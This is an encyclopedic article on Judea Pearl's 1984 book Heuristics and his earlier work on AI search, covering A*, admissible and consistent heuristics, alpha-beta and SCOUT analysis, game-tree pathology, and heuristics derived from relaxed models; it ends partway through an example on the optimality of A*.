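# Judea Pearl's "Heuristics" (1984) and his early work on AI search

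## Search in early AI and how Pearl came to it (1969–1979)

*Heuristics: Intelligent Search Strategies for Computer Problem Solving* is a 1984 book by Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). It is about search, or how a program can find a good move in a game or a good route to a goal without examining every possibility. Pearl is best known for his later work on Bayesian networks (graphs that make it practical to reason with probabilities) and a mathematics of cause and effect. He worked on search for about a decade before that, and the book collects that work.

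### Problems as search

Many early AI programs solved puzzles, proved theorems or played board games. Nearly all of these tasks can be described as a set of situations and the allowed moves that turn one situation into another. The situations are the nodes of a graph called the state space, and the moves are its edges. Solving the problem means finding a path from the starting node to a goal. In the eight-puzzle, where eight numbered tiles slide around a three-by-three frame, each node is an arrangement of the tiles and each edge is a single slide. Planning can be described the same way, with states of the world as nodes and actions as edges.

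From any starting arrangement of the eight-puzzle, a player can reach 181,440 arrangements, few enough for a computer to go through them all. Chess has far too many possibilities for that. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Claude Shannon (1950) estimated that a typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and 40 moves by each side give roughly 10¹²⁰. A machine that worked through one line of play every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. A lookup table of correct moves would also be impractical, since it would need around 10⁴³ entries.

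Exhaustive search is infeasible because the work grows exponentially with depth. If every position offers n moves, looking d moves ahead means examining nᵈ final positions, so each extra level multiplies the work by n. Search theorists call n the degree of the tree. An algorithm's branching factor is the factor by which its work grows with each extra level, and for exhaustive search it equals the degree. With 30 moves per position, a computer a thousand times faster can search only about two moves further ahead.

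So a program has to guess which options to spend time on. A heuristic is a rule or estimate, quick to compute, that indicates which option looks most promising. In *Questions and Answers*, a tribute to Pearl, Nils Nilsson quotes an everyday example from Pearl's book. A shopper choosing a cantaloupe can press the spot where it hung from the plant and then smell it. If the spot smells like the inside of a melon, the fruit is probably ripe. The test will sometimes mislead, but the only sure method is to cut the melons open.

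### Cheapest paths and A*

The classic way to use a heuristic in problems without an opponent is A* (pronounced "A star"), which Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael of the Stanford Research Institute published in 1968. Mathematicians already had algorithms that guaranteed the shortest path, but they took little interest in whether the computation was feasible. AI programmers had tricks that saved computation but came with no guarantees. A* was an attempt to guarantee the shortest path while saving computation.

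The algorithm keeps a list of open nodes, meaning nodes that it has reached but not yet expanded. (To expand a node is to generate everything one move away from it.) For each open node it computes

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of the cheapest path found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is the heuristic, an estimate of the cost still to go. A* always expands the open node with the lowest f. It stops when the node it selects is a goal.

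A route from a start S to a goal G can go through either of two towns, A or B. The roads are 4 km from S to A, 5 km from A to G, 3 km from S to B and 9 km from B to G. Here h is the straight-line distance to G, which is 5 km from A and 7 km from B. After expanding S, A* has f(A) = 4 + 5 = 9 and f(B) = 3 + 7 = 10, so it expands A and reaches G by a 9 km route. G now has the lowest f on the list, 9, so A* selects it and stops without expanding B. With h set to zero everywhere, A* would have expanded B first because B is closer to S.

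Straight-line distance works here because no road is shorter than a straight line. A heuristic that never exceeds the true remaining cost is admissible, and with an admissible heuristic A* always returns a lowest-cost path. This is because, while A* is running, some open node lies on a lowest-cost path and A* has reached it by that path. Its g is therefore exact and its h is not too high, so its f is at most C, the lowest possible cost. A goal node reached by a higher-cost route has an f above C, so A* will select the open node before it. Without an admissible heuristic, A* may return a longer path. If h(A) were 9 instead of 5, f(A) would be 13, and A* would expand B, reach G at a cost of 12 and stop, returning a path 3 km longer than the shortest one.

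There is also a stricter condition. A consistent heuristic is zero at the goal and never drops by more than the cost of the step taken:

h(m) ≤ c(m, n) + h(n)

where c(m, n) is the cost of the step from m to n. Chain these inequalities along a cheapest path to the goal and they add up to the statement that h(m) is at most the true remaining cost, so every consistent heuristic is admissible. The converse fails. Suppose the estimate is 8 at one node and 1 at the next, 6 km down the road. Both numbers may be safely low, yet the second wastes what the first implied: if the goal is at least 8 km from the first node, it is at least 2 km from the second. With a consistent heuristic, by the time A* expands a node it has already found the cheapest path to it and never has to reopen it.

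Hart, Nilsson and Raphael also proved that, when the heuristic is consistent, any other algorithm that guarantees an optimal path and has no better information must expand every node that A* expands, apart from ties. Pearl and Rina Dechter later examined how generally A* is optimal in this sense.

### Games, minimax and alpha-beta

Games require a different method, because an opponent chooses every second move. The minimax value of a position is its outcome when both sides play their best. A program can compute this value by working backwards from the end of the game, taking the highest value on its own turns and the lowest on the opponent's.

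A chess program cannot search to the end of the game, so Shannon proposed looking a fixed number of moves ahead, estimating the value of each position there with a static evaluation function, and taking maxima and minima of the estimates. His example function counted 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, subtracted half a point for each doubled, backward or isolated pawn, and added a tenth of a point for each available move. Shannon said that the half-point and tenth-point weights were guesses. He also warned that the score is meaningless in the middle of an exchange, because a side that has just captured a queen counts as a queen ahead until the other side recaptures.

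Alpha-beta pruning computes the same minimax value while skipping branches that cannot change it. Several researchers arrived at the idea independently in the early years of AI. Here is a tree with two moves for the program, A and B, and two replies to each:

```
             root: program to move
              /                \
     A: opponent to move    B: opponent to move
        /        \             /        \
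       3          5           2          ?
```

The program works from left to right. Under A it finds 3 and 5; the opponent would pick 3, so A is worth 3. Under B the first reply leads to 2, and the program can stop there. If the remaining position, shown by the question mark, is worth 100, the opponent will choose the 2 instead. If it is worth −50, the opponent will choose it, and B is worth −50. Either way B is worth at most 2, which is less than A, so the root is worth 3.

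In a deeper tree, the search keeps track of two numbers. Alpha is the best result the program can already secure on the current line of play, and beta is the lowest result the opponent can already hold the program to. The search abandons a position as soon as alpha is at least as large as beta. In the example, alpha is 3 when the search enters B, and the first reply lowers beta to 2.

How much this saves depends on the order in which the program examines the moves. If the program had started with B and found a 7 behind the question mark, B would have been worth 2. Neither the 3 nor the 5 under A would then have allowed a cutoff, and the program would have examined all four positions. Game programs therefore usually sort the moves by static evaluation first. Through the 1970s, nobody knew exactly how fast alpha-beta's work grows when the order is random, or whether some other method might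 beat it. Pearl later settled both questions.

### From computer memories to AI

Pearl came to AI search from hardware. His biographical page, *Judea Pearl*, lists a doctorate in electrical engineering from the Polytechnic Institute of Brooklyn in 1965, work on superconducting devices at RCA's laboratories in Princeton, and then a job on advanced memory systems at Electronic Memories in California. Pearl told Communications of the ACM that semiconductors wiped out everything else, including this line of work, and that people in the field had to find new jobs. The summary of the Computer History Museum's *Pearl, Judea oral history* (2022) gives the same reason for his move to UCLA. In *Turing Award Winner*, a 2026 interview with Ryan Peterman, Pearl put more weight on his frustration with running a development group, where neither the chemistry nor the personnel work suited him.

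In that interview he was unsure whether UCLA hired him in 1969 or 1970; the biographical page says 1970. His accounts of his first years there also differ slightly. He told Communications of the ACM that academia had no use for his hardware expertise, but he told Peterman that the university had him teach a course on computer memories. He then turned to pattern recognition and image compression, and from there drifted back to an older interest in how the brain works and whether a computer could do the same.

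Pearl was teaching AI by January 1972, when Edward Purcell took his class. Purcell describes it in *Fond Memories From an Old Student*. The textbook was Nilsson's *Problem-Solving Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, published the year before. Nilsson was one of the inventors of A*, and his book concentrated on search and logic, then the two core methods of the field. In later seminars Pearl added Howard Raiffa's *Decision Analysis*, Duncan Luce and Raiffa's *Games and Decisions* and the first volume of *Foundations of Measurement*, works about choosing under uncertainty and what is required to measure judgments numerically.

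That reading bears directly on what Pearl says attracted him to game playing. He explained to Peterman that a chess program can use its time in two ways. It can compute a more careful static evaluation, the counterpart of a player's gut feeling about a position, or it can use a crude evaluation and search deeper. With 30 moves per position and exhaustive search, an evaluation that takes 30 times as long to compute reduces the search depth by one level. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much better the evaluation is. Pearl now describes this in terms of Daniel Kahneman's fast and slow thinking, which must be hindsight because Kahneman's book dates from 2011, but the trade-off was in Shannon's design from the start.

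Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which Pearl calls the first machine learning, improved its evaluation of positions by adjusting the weights on their features after playing many games. When Purcell, by then Pearl's first doctoral student, couldn't find a thesis topic, Pearl suggested a similar idea, learning heuristics for search algorithms.

Purcell finished the thesis, *Machine Learning of Heuristics for Ordered-Search Algorithms*, in June 1978. As Purcell describes it, the heuristic had adjustable weights, and the program corrected them during an A*-like search, much as a perceptron (an early learning device) adjusts its weights after a mistake. The program could not check its estimates against the true distance to the goal, h*, because h* is unknown during a search. But h* must have certain properties that a program can check locally, using only the step costs and the ordering of the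 nodes it meets. One such property is consistency, which means that the true distance never drops by more than the cost of a step. If the estimate falls by 6 across a step that costs 4, at least one of the two estimates is wrong, and the program can detect this without having found the goal.

Purcell acknowledges that these properties are necessary but not sufficient. An estimate of zero everywhere passes the step-cost check but gives the search no guidance.

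### The question about intuition

In the preface to *Heuristics*, Pearl wrote that the study of heuristics draws inspiration from how much people accomplish with "that simplistic, unreliable information source known as intuition". People drive cars while hardly thinking about how they work. They write complex programs while considering only a fraction of what might happen when they run, and they get through delicate social situations by guessing what everyone else expects. Nilsson sees the question of how people manage this behind all of Pearl's later work too. Pearl wrote the preface at the end of the search period, so it is weaker evidence for what he had in mind in 1972, though a thesis on improving rough estimates, on a topic of his choosing, fits it well.

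The mathematical question is how accurate the rough estimate h has to be. Pearl's 1981 survey, *Heuristic Search Theory*, starts from two extremes. If the goal is N steps away and h is perfect, A* reaches it in N steps. If h is zero everywhere, the search is exhaustive and the work grows exponentially with N. During the 1970s, Ira Pohl and John Gaschnig had analyzed some of the cases in between, assuming the errors fall where they do the most harm. In this worst case, the work grows only linearly if the error stays below a fixed number of steps, but exponentially if the error is a fixed percentage of the distance.

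A little algebra shows why. Suppose that every step has length 1 and the search leaves the correct path D steps from the goal, then goes j steps down a wrong branch. It has to come back up those j steps, so a path through this node is 2j steps longer than the correct path. A* still expands the node if the heuristic underestimates the remaining distance by more than 2j. If the error is at most 4 steps, A* goes at most two levels down any wrong branch. But if the error is 10% of the remaining distance, which is now D + j, A* keeps going while 0.1(D + j) > 2j, or j < D/19. That is 5 levels when the goal is 100 steps away and 52 levels when it is 1,000 steps away, and the number of nodes multiplies at each level.

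In 1980 N. Huyn, Dechter and Pearl replaced the adversary with random errors and found that the average work still grows exponentially unless large percentage errors are rare. Pearl reported that typical errors can grow no faster than the logarithm of the distance if the work is to grow only as a power of N. Human intuition is surely not that precise, which makes the preface's question harder. Pearl's survey suggests one way around this problem, which is to stop insisting on the best path. With an admissible heuristic, A* spends much of its time choosing among equally good solutions. The literature had many examples of heuristics that sometimes overestimate the distance but outperform every known admissible one and still find the best path very often.

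## How much of a game tree must be searched (1980–1983)

To find out how fast alpha-beta's work grows when the moves come in random order, Pearl used a model simple enough to solve exactly.

### A game tree with random endings

In the model, every position offers n moves, every game lasts d moves, and the value of each final position is an independent random number from the same distribution. *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) describes a game, also invented by Pearl, that produces such trees. The players take a square board with 2, 4, 8 or more squares on a side and write a 1 or a 0 on each square at random. The first player cuts the board in half vertically and throws one half away. The second player does the same horizontally with what is left. They take turns until a single square remains. If it holds a 1, the player who moved last wins.

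Let x be the chance that a square is good for the first player. The second player makes the last cut, so just before it the first player is winning only if both squares are good, which has probability x². One move earlier, the first player chooses between two such pairs and needs only one of them to be winning. The probability of that is 1 − (1 − x²)². With n moves per position, adding one move by each side changes the first player's chance from x to

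1 − (1 − xⁿ)ⁿ

Repeating the calculation gives the chance in longer and longer games. For n = 2 it goes like this:

| Length of game (moves) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting from 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.740 | 0.795 | 0.865 | 0.936 | 0.985 | 0.999 |
| Starting from 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.438 | 0.346 | 0.225 | 0.099 | 0.019 | 0.001 |

The formula above leaves a value between 0.5 and 0.7 unchanged. Pearl called this value ξ (the Greek letter xi), the positive root of xⁿ + x = 1. For this x, 1 − xⁿ equals x, so the formula becomes 1 − xⁿ, which is x again. For n = 2, ξ is about 0.618. If fair coin flips decide the squares, the starting probability of 0.5 is below ξ, so the second player wins nearly every long game.

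The same reasoning applies to final positions with scores if every score above a chosen value v counts as a win. The minimax value of a deep tree is almost certainly above v if more than a fraction ξ of the final positions score above v, and almost certainly not if fewer do. With two moves per position and scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, the minimax value of a deep tree is about 38.

The threshold is also where the search is hard. Suppose a program only wants to know whether the first player wins, and checks the moves from left to right. When the second player is to move, the program can stop at the first reply that beats the first player. If each reply is good for the first player with probability ξ, the program checks on average

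1 + ξ + ξ² + … + ξⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − ξⁿ)/(1 − ξ) = ξ/(1 − ξ)

replies. When the first player is to move, the program can stop at the first winning move. Each move fails with probability 1 − ξⁿ, which is again ξ, so the average is the same. Every extra level therefore multiplies the work by ξ/(1 − ξ), or 1.618 for n = 2. Away from the threshold the chances soon settle near 0 or 1. The program then needs one move at one level and all n at the next, so its work grows by only √n per level.

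### SCOUT

Pearl (1980), in *SCOUT*, turned these yes-or-no checks into a complete search algorithm. When the program is to move, SCOUT works as follows:

1. It finds the exact value of the first move by applying SCOUT to the position that results. Call this value v.
2. It runs a routine called TEST on the next move, which finds out only whether the move is worth more than v.
3. If the answer is no, it drops the move. If the answer is yes, it goes back, finds the move's exact value and makes that the new v.
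4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for the remaining moves.

On the opponent's turn, it tests for "less than v" instead. In the alpha-beta example, where move A led to 3 or 5 and the first reply to B led to 2, SCOUT finds that A is worth 3 and tests whether B is worth more. The test stops at the 2, which shows that B is worth less. If the replies to B had led to 7 and 8, TEST would have examined both, and SCOUT would have had to search B again to find that it is worth 7.

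This double work does not change the growth rate of the search. With random values, the second move has a 1 in 2 chance of being the best so far, the third a 1 in 3 chance, and so on. With ten moves, SCOUT fully evaluates an average of about 2.9. The work of testing grows by a factor of 5.1 per level, so in a deep tree the tests account for most of the work.

Pearl proved that SCOUT's branching factor is ξ/(1 − ξ) and that no directional algorithm (one that examines final positions in an order fixed in advance) can have a lower one. Alpha-beta is also directional, so its branching factor could at best equal SCOUT's, but nobody knew whether it did.

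### The branching factor of alpha-beta

In 1969, James Slagle and John Dixon worked out the best and worst cases for alpha-beta on a tree of depth d with n moves at each position. It examines about 2n^(d/2) final positions with the best possible move order, and all nᵈ in the worst case. The average case was harder to analyze, and *On the Branching Factor of the Alpha-Beta Pruning Algorithm* (Baudet, 1977) reviews the early attempts. Samuel Fuller, John Gaschnig and James Gillogly found a formula in 1973, but it was too unwieldy to compute for large trees. In 1975, Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore analyzed a simpler version without deep cutoffs, which use a bound from further up the tree than the position's immediate parent. The branching factor of this version grows like n/log n, and Knuth and Moore conjectured that deep cutoffs would make little difference.

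Baudet proved them right about the growth rate but could only establish upper and lower bounds on the branching factor. For n = 35, about the number of moves available in a chess middle-game position, the bounds are 12.8 and 15.5. Searching ten levels would take more than six times as much work at the upper bound as at the lower.

In 1981, Pearl proved in *The Solution for the Branching Factor of the Alpha-Beta Pruning Algorithm* that alpha-beta's branching factor is exactly the lower bound, ξ/(1 − ξ). The proof starts from Baudet's integral for the average number of final positions examined. The integral contains a product with one factor for each pair of levels. Each factor is the number of moves a left-to-right check needs over those two levels, given the current chance x of a win. Baudet obtained his upper bound by giving every factor its largest possible value. But a factor reaches that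 value at an x below ξ, and x changes from one pair of levels to the next unless it equals ξ.

To make this precise, Pearl used the fact that alpha-beta's work depends on the order of the scores and not their sizes, so every continuous distribution gives the same average. He chose a distribution that keeps its shape under minimaxing, so that each further pair of levels only stretches or shrinks it. The factors are then the same function at different scales. Some of them can exceed the value at ξ, but their combined excess multiplies the total work by at most a constant, however deep the tree. The branching factor is the limit of the d-th root of the total work as the depth d grows, so the constant does not affect it.

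| Moves per position (n) | ξ | Alpha-beta, random order: ξ/(1 − ξ) | Alpha-beta, best order: √n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.618 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 0.835 | 5.1 | 3.2 |
| 35 | 0.928 | 12.8 | 5.9 |

For n up to about 1,000, Pearl found that ξ/(1 − ξ) is close to 0.925 × n^0.747, or very roughly n^(3/4). Exhaustive search to depth d evaluates nᵈ positions, and alpha-beta to depth D evaluates about n^(3D/4), so the two are equal when D is 4/3 of d. This is what Pearl meant by saying that pruning lets a program search about 4/3 as deep. In the time an exhaustive search needs to look six moves ahead, alpha-beta can look about eight moves ahead, or twelve with the best possible move order.

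### Whether anything can do better

Pearl's theorem compares alpha-beta only with other directional algorithms. In 1979 George Stockman had published SSS*, which is not directional. It keeps a list of unfinished lines of play, each with an upper bound on what the program could get from it, and always works on the one with the highest bound, much as A* works on the node with the lowest f. SSS* examines fewer final positions than alpha-beta, but in 1981 Pearl suspected that the gain was marginal and that the branching factor was no lower.

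Igor Roizen and Pearl confirmed this in 1983 in *A Minimax Algorithm Better than Alpha-Beta? Yes and No*, which adds "Yes and No" to the title of Stockman's paper. SSS* examines fewer positions than alpha-beta at a given depth, but its branching factor is the same, and it takes more time and memory. Marsland and Campbell judged it not significantly better than alpha-beta when moves are well ordered (*Parallel Search of Strongly Ordered Game Trees*, 1982). According to the Chessprogramming wiki's page on SSS* and Dual*, later researchers showed that a series of alpha-beta searches with a memory table does the same job, and Wim Pijls and Arie de Bruin declared SSS* "dead" at a conference in 1996.

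An undiscovered algorithm might still have beaten alpha-beta. Pearl had reduced the problem to win-or-loss trees in which each final position is a win with probability ξ. If no algorithm beats a left-to-right check on those trees, none has a lower branching factor than alpha-beta. He wrote in 1981 that even this reduced problem seemed far from solution, but Michael Tarsi solved it two years later by proving that the left-to-right check is the best possible on average for uniform trees with independent random values.

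Saks and Wigderson (1986), in *Probabilistic Boolean Decision Trees and the Complexity of Evaluating Game Trees*, dropped the assumption of random values. An adversary who knows how a program chooses which positions to examine can set the values so that the program has to examine all of them. Choosing the order of moves at random prevents this and, with two moves per position, lowers the worst-case branching factor from 2 to about 1.69. Heiman and Wigderson (1991), in *Randomized vs. deterministic decision tree complexity for read-once Boolean functions*, proved a bound that limits how much randomness can help. On any game tree with N final positions, randomized alpha-beta has to evaluate at least about N^0.51 of them.

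Pearl later told Peterman that he had proved alpha-beta optimal and that "You cannot do better" in the number of positions inspected. He said the proof surprised even Knuth, who had questioned whether alpha-beta was optimal. Pearl's claim of optimality is too strong if taken literally, because SSS* inspects fewer positions at any given depth. But Pearl's and Tarsi's theorems together establish that no algorithm has a lower average branching factor when the values are random and independent.

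### When good moves come first

Chess programs sort their moves before searching them. Marsland and Campbell call a tree strongly ordered if the best move is first in the list 70% of the time and in the first quarter of the list 90% of the time, and they report that the usual sorting methods tend to produce such trees. They simulated trees with 24 moves per position and a depth of four, which have 331,776 final positions. Alpha-beta examined an average of 10,425 of these with random ordering and 2,946 with strong ordering, compared with a minimum of 1,151.

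Ken Thompson and Joe Condon's chess machine Belle did better still. In middle-game positions with 35 to 40 moves, each extra level multiplied its work by between 5 and 6, less than half of Pearl's 12.8, partly because Belle kept a table of positions it had already searched. Pearl's number is best treated as a baseline for a program that has no information about which moves are good.

Pearl also studied what happens when a program has some idea which moves are good, and he sent draft chapters on it to John McCarthy, the AI pioneer at Stanford who had thought of alpha-beta in 1956. McCarthy (1983) replied on April 14 that he hadn't read the chapters but had looked at one section. He had "some doubt" about Pearl's finding that the functions are flat near good orderings, which apparently meant that improving an already good order saves little work. McCarthy thought the key was to put an adequate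 move first, after which the order of the others doesn't matter. He also thought that a program should not sort moves with the same evaluation it uses to choose one. When sorting, it can be more adventurous and try queen sacrifices early, since most of them quickly turn out to be bad.

McCarthy's broader worry was that a realistic model would have to include the work spent on sorting, which seemed to him hard to formulate and even harder to compute with. He said he had not gone through Pearl's mathematics, so his letter is not evidence of a mistake in it. Marsland and Campbell's simulation gives his doubt a little support, because search with strong ordering still took about two and a half times the minimum. But strong ordering meant that the first move was best 70% of the time, which is some way from a perfect order. McCarthy also said that the LISP program he used to explain alpha-beta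 on blackboards had a bug, so it implemented only the weaker form of the algorithm.

SCOUT works well when moves are well ordered, because if the first move is usually the best, TEST rarely leads to a second search. Principal variation search, which other researchers developed at about the same time, also relies on good ordering. It searches the first move fully, then tests the others with alpha-beta itself, setting alpha and beta one point apart. Because scores are whole numbers, none can fall between the two, so the search can only establish whether the move beats the current best. In Marsland and Campbell's experience, principal variation search was about 13% faster than alpha-beta with a narrow starting window.

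Alexander Reinefeld's NegaScout (1983) combined SCOUT with these narrow windows. It was still taught at university in 2018, when *Scout and NegaScout* (Hsu, 2018) introduced it through Pearl's idea of testing a branch before evaluating it. The chess engine Stockfish still searches this way. Version 17.1, from 2025, tries later moves with a one-point window and searches a move again if it beats the current best.

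### When searching deeper makes play worse

All this work on efficiency assumed that a deeper search leads to better moves. Around 1980 Dana Nau and Don Beal independently found games where it leads to worse ones. Nau called such games pathological. Nau's 1982 paper shows this in Pearl's board-splitting game, with a program that evaluates a board by counting the 1s on it. Nau looked at positions where one of the two moves wins and the other loses. With 15 moves left, the program chose correctly 58.8% of the time when it searched one move ahead, but only 50.1% of the time when it searched 13 moves ahead, barely better than choosing at random.

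The count becomes more reliable as the board shrinks, and with three moves left it picks the right move 94.7% of the time, so poor evaluations near the end of the game don't explain the problem. It arises because minimaxing can multiply errors. Suppose both of a player's moves lose, and the evaluation mistakes a losing position for a winning one 5% of the time. The player needs only one winning move, so a single mistake makes the position look won, which happens nearly 10% of the time. A search one level deeper therefore needs evaluations about twice as accurate to keep this kind of error from increasing.

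In 1983 Pearl analyzed the problem for a class of games and a wide range of evaluation functions. He showed that the error must fall by more than half with each extra level to avoid pathology, as Nau reports in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* (1983). Chess evaluations don't improve nearly that fast, yet chess programs play better when they search deeper. Pearl attributed this to traps in real games, which are lines of play that end early. A deeper search finds more of these endings, and their values are certain. When he scattered final positions at random through all levels of the tree, the pathology disappeared.

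Another explanation, from Nau, was that neighboring positions in chess tend to be similar in strength, whereas in Pearl's game they are independent. To test it, he kept the rules of Pearl's game but built up the values of the squares from small random steps along the branches of the tree, so nearby positions shared many of the same steps. With 14 moves left, looking one move ahead gave the right choice 87.7% of the time, and looking 12 moves ahead did so 98.1% of the time. Devroye and Kamoun later studied similar trees in *Random Minimax Game Trees* (1996) and found that the value at the root changes continuously with the odds, while in Pearl's model it jumps at ξ.

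In both explanations, the pathology comes from assumptions that made Pearl's tree easy to analyze, and there may be more than one way to remove it. Luštrek (2008), in *Pathology in heuristic search*, found that with real-valued positions, modeling the evaluation's errors appropriately is enough. However, researchers have found pathological cases in real games, in a few chess endgames and in the African game of kalah.

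Pearl also suggested replacing minimax with a rule that turns each evaluation into a probability of winning and combines the probabilities as if they were independent. If a player can choose between moves with winning chances of 0.6 and 0.5, minimax values the position at 0.6. Pearl's rule gives 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, the chance that at least one of the moves wins. Nau tested a version of this rule in 1983. In Pearl's game, it avoided the pathology and chose the right move significantly more often than minimax. In the game with related neighbors, the two methods did about equally well. But Pearl's rule won only slightly more often than minimax when Nau played them against each other over 3,200 games.

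## Where heuristics come from and when A* is the best algorithm (1982–1985)

Both A* and alpha-beta need someone to supply the estimates that guide them. In *On the Discovery and Generation of Certain Heuristics*, Pearl (1983) asked how people come up with such estimates and whether a program could do the same. He answered that people solve an easier version of the problem in their heads and use the cost of that solution as the estimate.

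Pearl started from the eight-puzzle, where the usual heuristic adds up how far each tile is from its place. People readily accept that this sum never overestimates the number of moves, even though nobody can check it position by position and the true distance is unknown for almost every position. Pearl thought they reason roughly that the sum would be exactly right if each tile could move without regard to the others, and that in the real game the tiles get in each other's way, which can only add moves. Someone who argues this way has replaced the puzzle with what Pearl called a relaxed model, an easier version of a problem made by deleting some of the conditions that restrict its moves.

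### Three heuristics from one puzzle

A program can only delete conditions if someone has written them down. Pearl used the notation of STRIPS, a robot-planning program from 1971. Sliding tile x from cell y to cell z looks like this:

- Must be true beforehand: ON(x, y), CLEAR(z), ADJ(y, z)
- Becomes true: ON(x, z), CLEAR(y)
- Becomes false: ON(x, y), CLEAR(z)

ON(x, y) means that tile x is on cell y, CLEAR(z) that cell z is empty, and ADJ(y, z) that the two cells are next to each other. Deleting conditions from the first line gives three easier puzzles:

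- Without CLEAR and ADJ, the player can put any tile anywhere, even on top of another tile. Every misplaced tile takes one move, so the solution length is the number of misplaced tiles. This is h1.
- Without CLEAR, tiles still move one cell at a time but can climb over each other. The solution length is the sum of the tiles' horizontal and vertical distances from their places, known as the Manhattan distance. This is h2.
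- Without ADJ, any tile can jump into the empty cell. The shortest solution fills the empty cell with the tile that belongs there or, if the cell should stay empty, with any misplaced tile, and repeats. Its length is h3.

In Pearl's example, the player has three possible moves:

```
start      A          B          C          goal
2 _ 3      _ 2 3      2 8 3      2 3 _      1 2 3
1 8 4      1 8 4      1 _ 4      1 8 4      8 _ 4
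7 6 5      7 6 5      7 6 5      7 6 5      7 6 5
```

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1, misplaced tiles | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| h2, Manhattan distance | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| h3, jumps into the empty cell | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| True distance | 2 | 4 | 4 |

In B, tiles 1, 2 and 8 are out of place, so h1 is 3. The 8 is two cells from its place and the 1 and 2 are each one cell away, so h2 is 4. The empty cell is already in the center, where it belongs, so the player has to move a misplaced tile there and then make three more moves, which makes h3 4. All three heuristics correctly favor A, but h1 makes B look closer to the goal than C when it isn't.

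Each misplaced tile is at least one cell from home, so h2 is never lower than h1 and guides A* better. John Gaschnig introduced h3, which is only slightly better than h1, in 1979, eleven years after A*. Pearl found the delay encouraging because it suggested that systematic deletion could find heuristics that people miss. A program could also split a condition into parts and delete only one. For example, two cells are adjacent if they touch and share a row or column. Deleting only the row-or-column requirement gives a puzzle closer to the original than deleting the whole condition does.

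### Tours and spanning trees

The traveling salesman problem is to find the shortest tour that visits every city once and returns to the start. Partway through a search, the program has the beginning of a tour and needs an estimate of the remaining length that is never too high. The rest of the tour is a path through the unvisited cities, so its roads connect all of those cities and at most two of them meet at any city.

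If the program drops the two-road limit, it only has to find the shortest network of roads that connects the cities, called the minimum spanning tree, which takes about N² steps for N cities. If it instead drops the requirement that the roads connect all the cities, the solution may consist of separate loops, and finding it takes about N³ steps.

Suppose three towns are evenly spaced on a circle with a radius of 10 km, and a fourth is at the center. The three roads to the center form the spanning tree, which is 30 km long. A path that starts in one outer town, ends in another and visits all four is about 37 km long, so the estimate is low but fairly close.

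### Why these heuristics are consistent

The cost of an optimal solution to a relaxed model is always a consistent heuristic, so it is zero at the goal and never drops by more than the cost of a step. To see why, let h(n) be the lowest cost of getting from n to the goal in the relaxed model, and let c(n, m) be the cost of a step from n to m in the original problem. Deleting conditions removes no moves and makes none more expensive. In the relaxed model, therefore, one way to reach the goal from n is to step to m and take the cheapest route from there, which costs at most c(n, m) + h(m). The cheapest route from n can't cost more than this, so

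h(n) ≤ c(n, m) + h(m)

At the goal nothing remains to be done, so h is zero.

Pearl thought this explained why most heuristics that people invent are consistent as well as admissible. He invited readers to try to invent an eight-puzzle heuristic that is admissible but not consistent, and expected them to find it hard. His account of how people think is plausible, but he supported it with examples rather than experiments on people.

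### Is the easier problem easy enough?

An estimate is useful only if computing it takes less work than the search it saves. In 1981 Marco Valtorta proved that a program computing its estimates by blind search of the relaxed problem does more work than a blind search of the original problem.

For example, suppose the optimal solution has a cost of 20, and A* reaches a node p at a cost of 8. The estimated remaining cost from p is 13, for a total of 21, so A* never expands p. It also avoids m, a node 5 beyond p, which a blind search of the original problem would have expanded at a cost of 8 + 5 = 13. But the program computed the estimate for p by running a blind search from p, which expanded every node closer than 13, including m.

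Pearl concluded that a program should look for relaxed models it can solve without such a search. The sign of such a model is that it is decomposable, meaning that the program can achieve each part of the goal separately. In the model behind h2, moving one tile home never disturbs another, so the program can find a shortest path for each tile and add up the lengths. On an N × N board this takes about N⁴ steps, whereas solving the real puzzle optimally by search takes exponentially many. The models behind h3 and the spanning tree are only partly decomposable, but a program can still solve them without backtracking if it takes the subgoals in the right order.

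Pearl proposed deleting conditions one at a time until a decomposable model appeared. This could take a long time, but the resulting heuristic would work for every instance of the problem. In 1983 his group at UCLA was still working on this approach.

Pearl credited Gaschnig, Valtorta, Marco Somalvico and Dennis Kibler with independently developing the idea that heuristics are information from simplified models, and said that Stan Rosenschein had first described it to him in 1979. *Mechanical Generation of Admissible Heuristics*, a chapter by Holte, Schaeffer and Felner in a tribute volume to Pearl, traces the idea to Somalvico's group in Milan, which worked on it from 1973 to 1979 and had already proved that such heuristics are consistent. The chapter describes Pearl as an important early promoter. Pearl claimed only the systematic search for decomposable models as his own.

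### When A* is optimal

Whether A* is the best algorithm also depends on consistency. In *Generalized Best-First Search Strategies and the Optimality of A** (1985), Dechter and Pearl showed that the 1968 argument by Hart, Nilsson and Raphael did not settle the question for all admissible heuristics, although many researchers believed it had. The argument overlooked algorithms that use the same estimates as A* but derive more information from them.

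They called an algorithm optimal if, on every problem, it never expands a node that a rival skips, where the rivals are all the algorithms that, like A*, guarantee a shortest path whenever the heuristic is admissible. This standard is demanding, since an algorithm fails it if a rival skips just one of the nodes it expands, even if the rival expands a thousand extra ones. But a looser standard would be hard to defend without knowing which problems are common, because anyone could add an enormous tree below the skipped node, so that the rival expands far fewer nodes overall.

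Here is a small map, adapted from one of their counterexamples, on which A* fails the test. All roads are one-way, and h is the estimated distance to the goal G:

```
S --3 km--> A (h = 1)  ----> a maze of short roads
S --2 km--> B (h = 20) --1 km--> A
S --5 km--> C (h = 5)  --5 km--> G
```

Suppose the maze is a dead end and the estimates inside it are zero. None of the estimates is too high, so the heuristic is admissible. A* computes f(A) = 4, f(B) = 22 and f(C) = 10. It must expand A, then every junction in the maze less than 7 km from A, before it can finish with the 10 km route through C.

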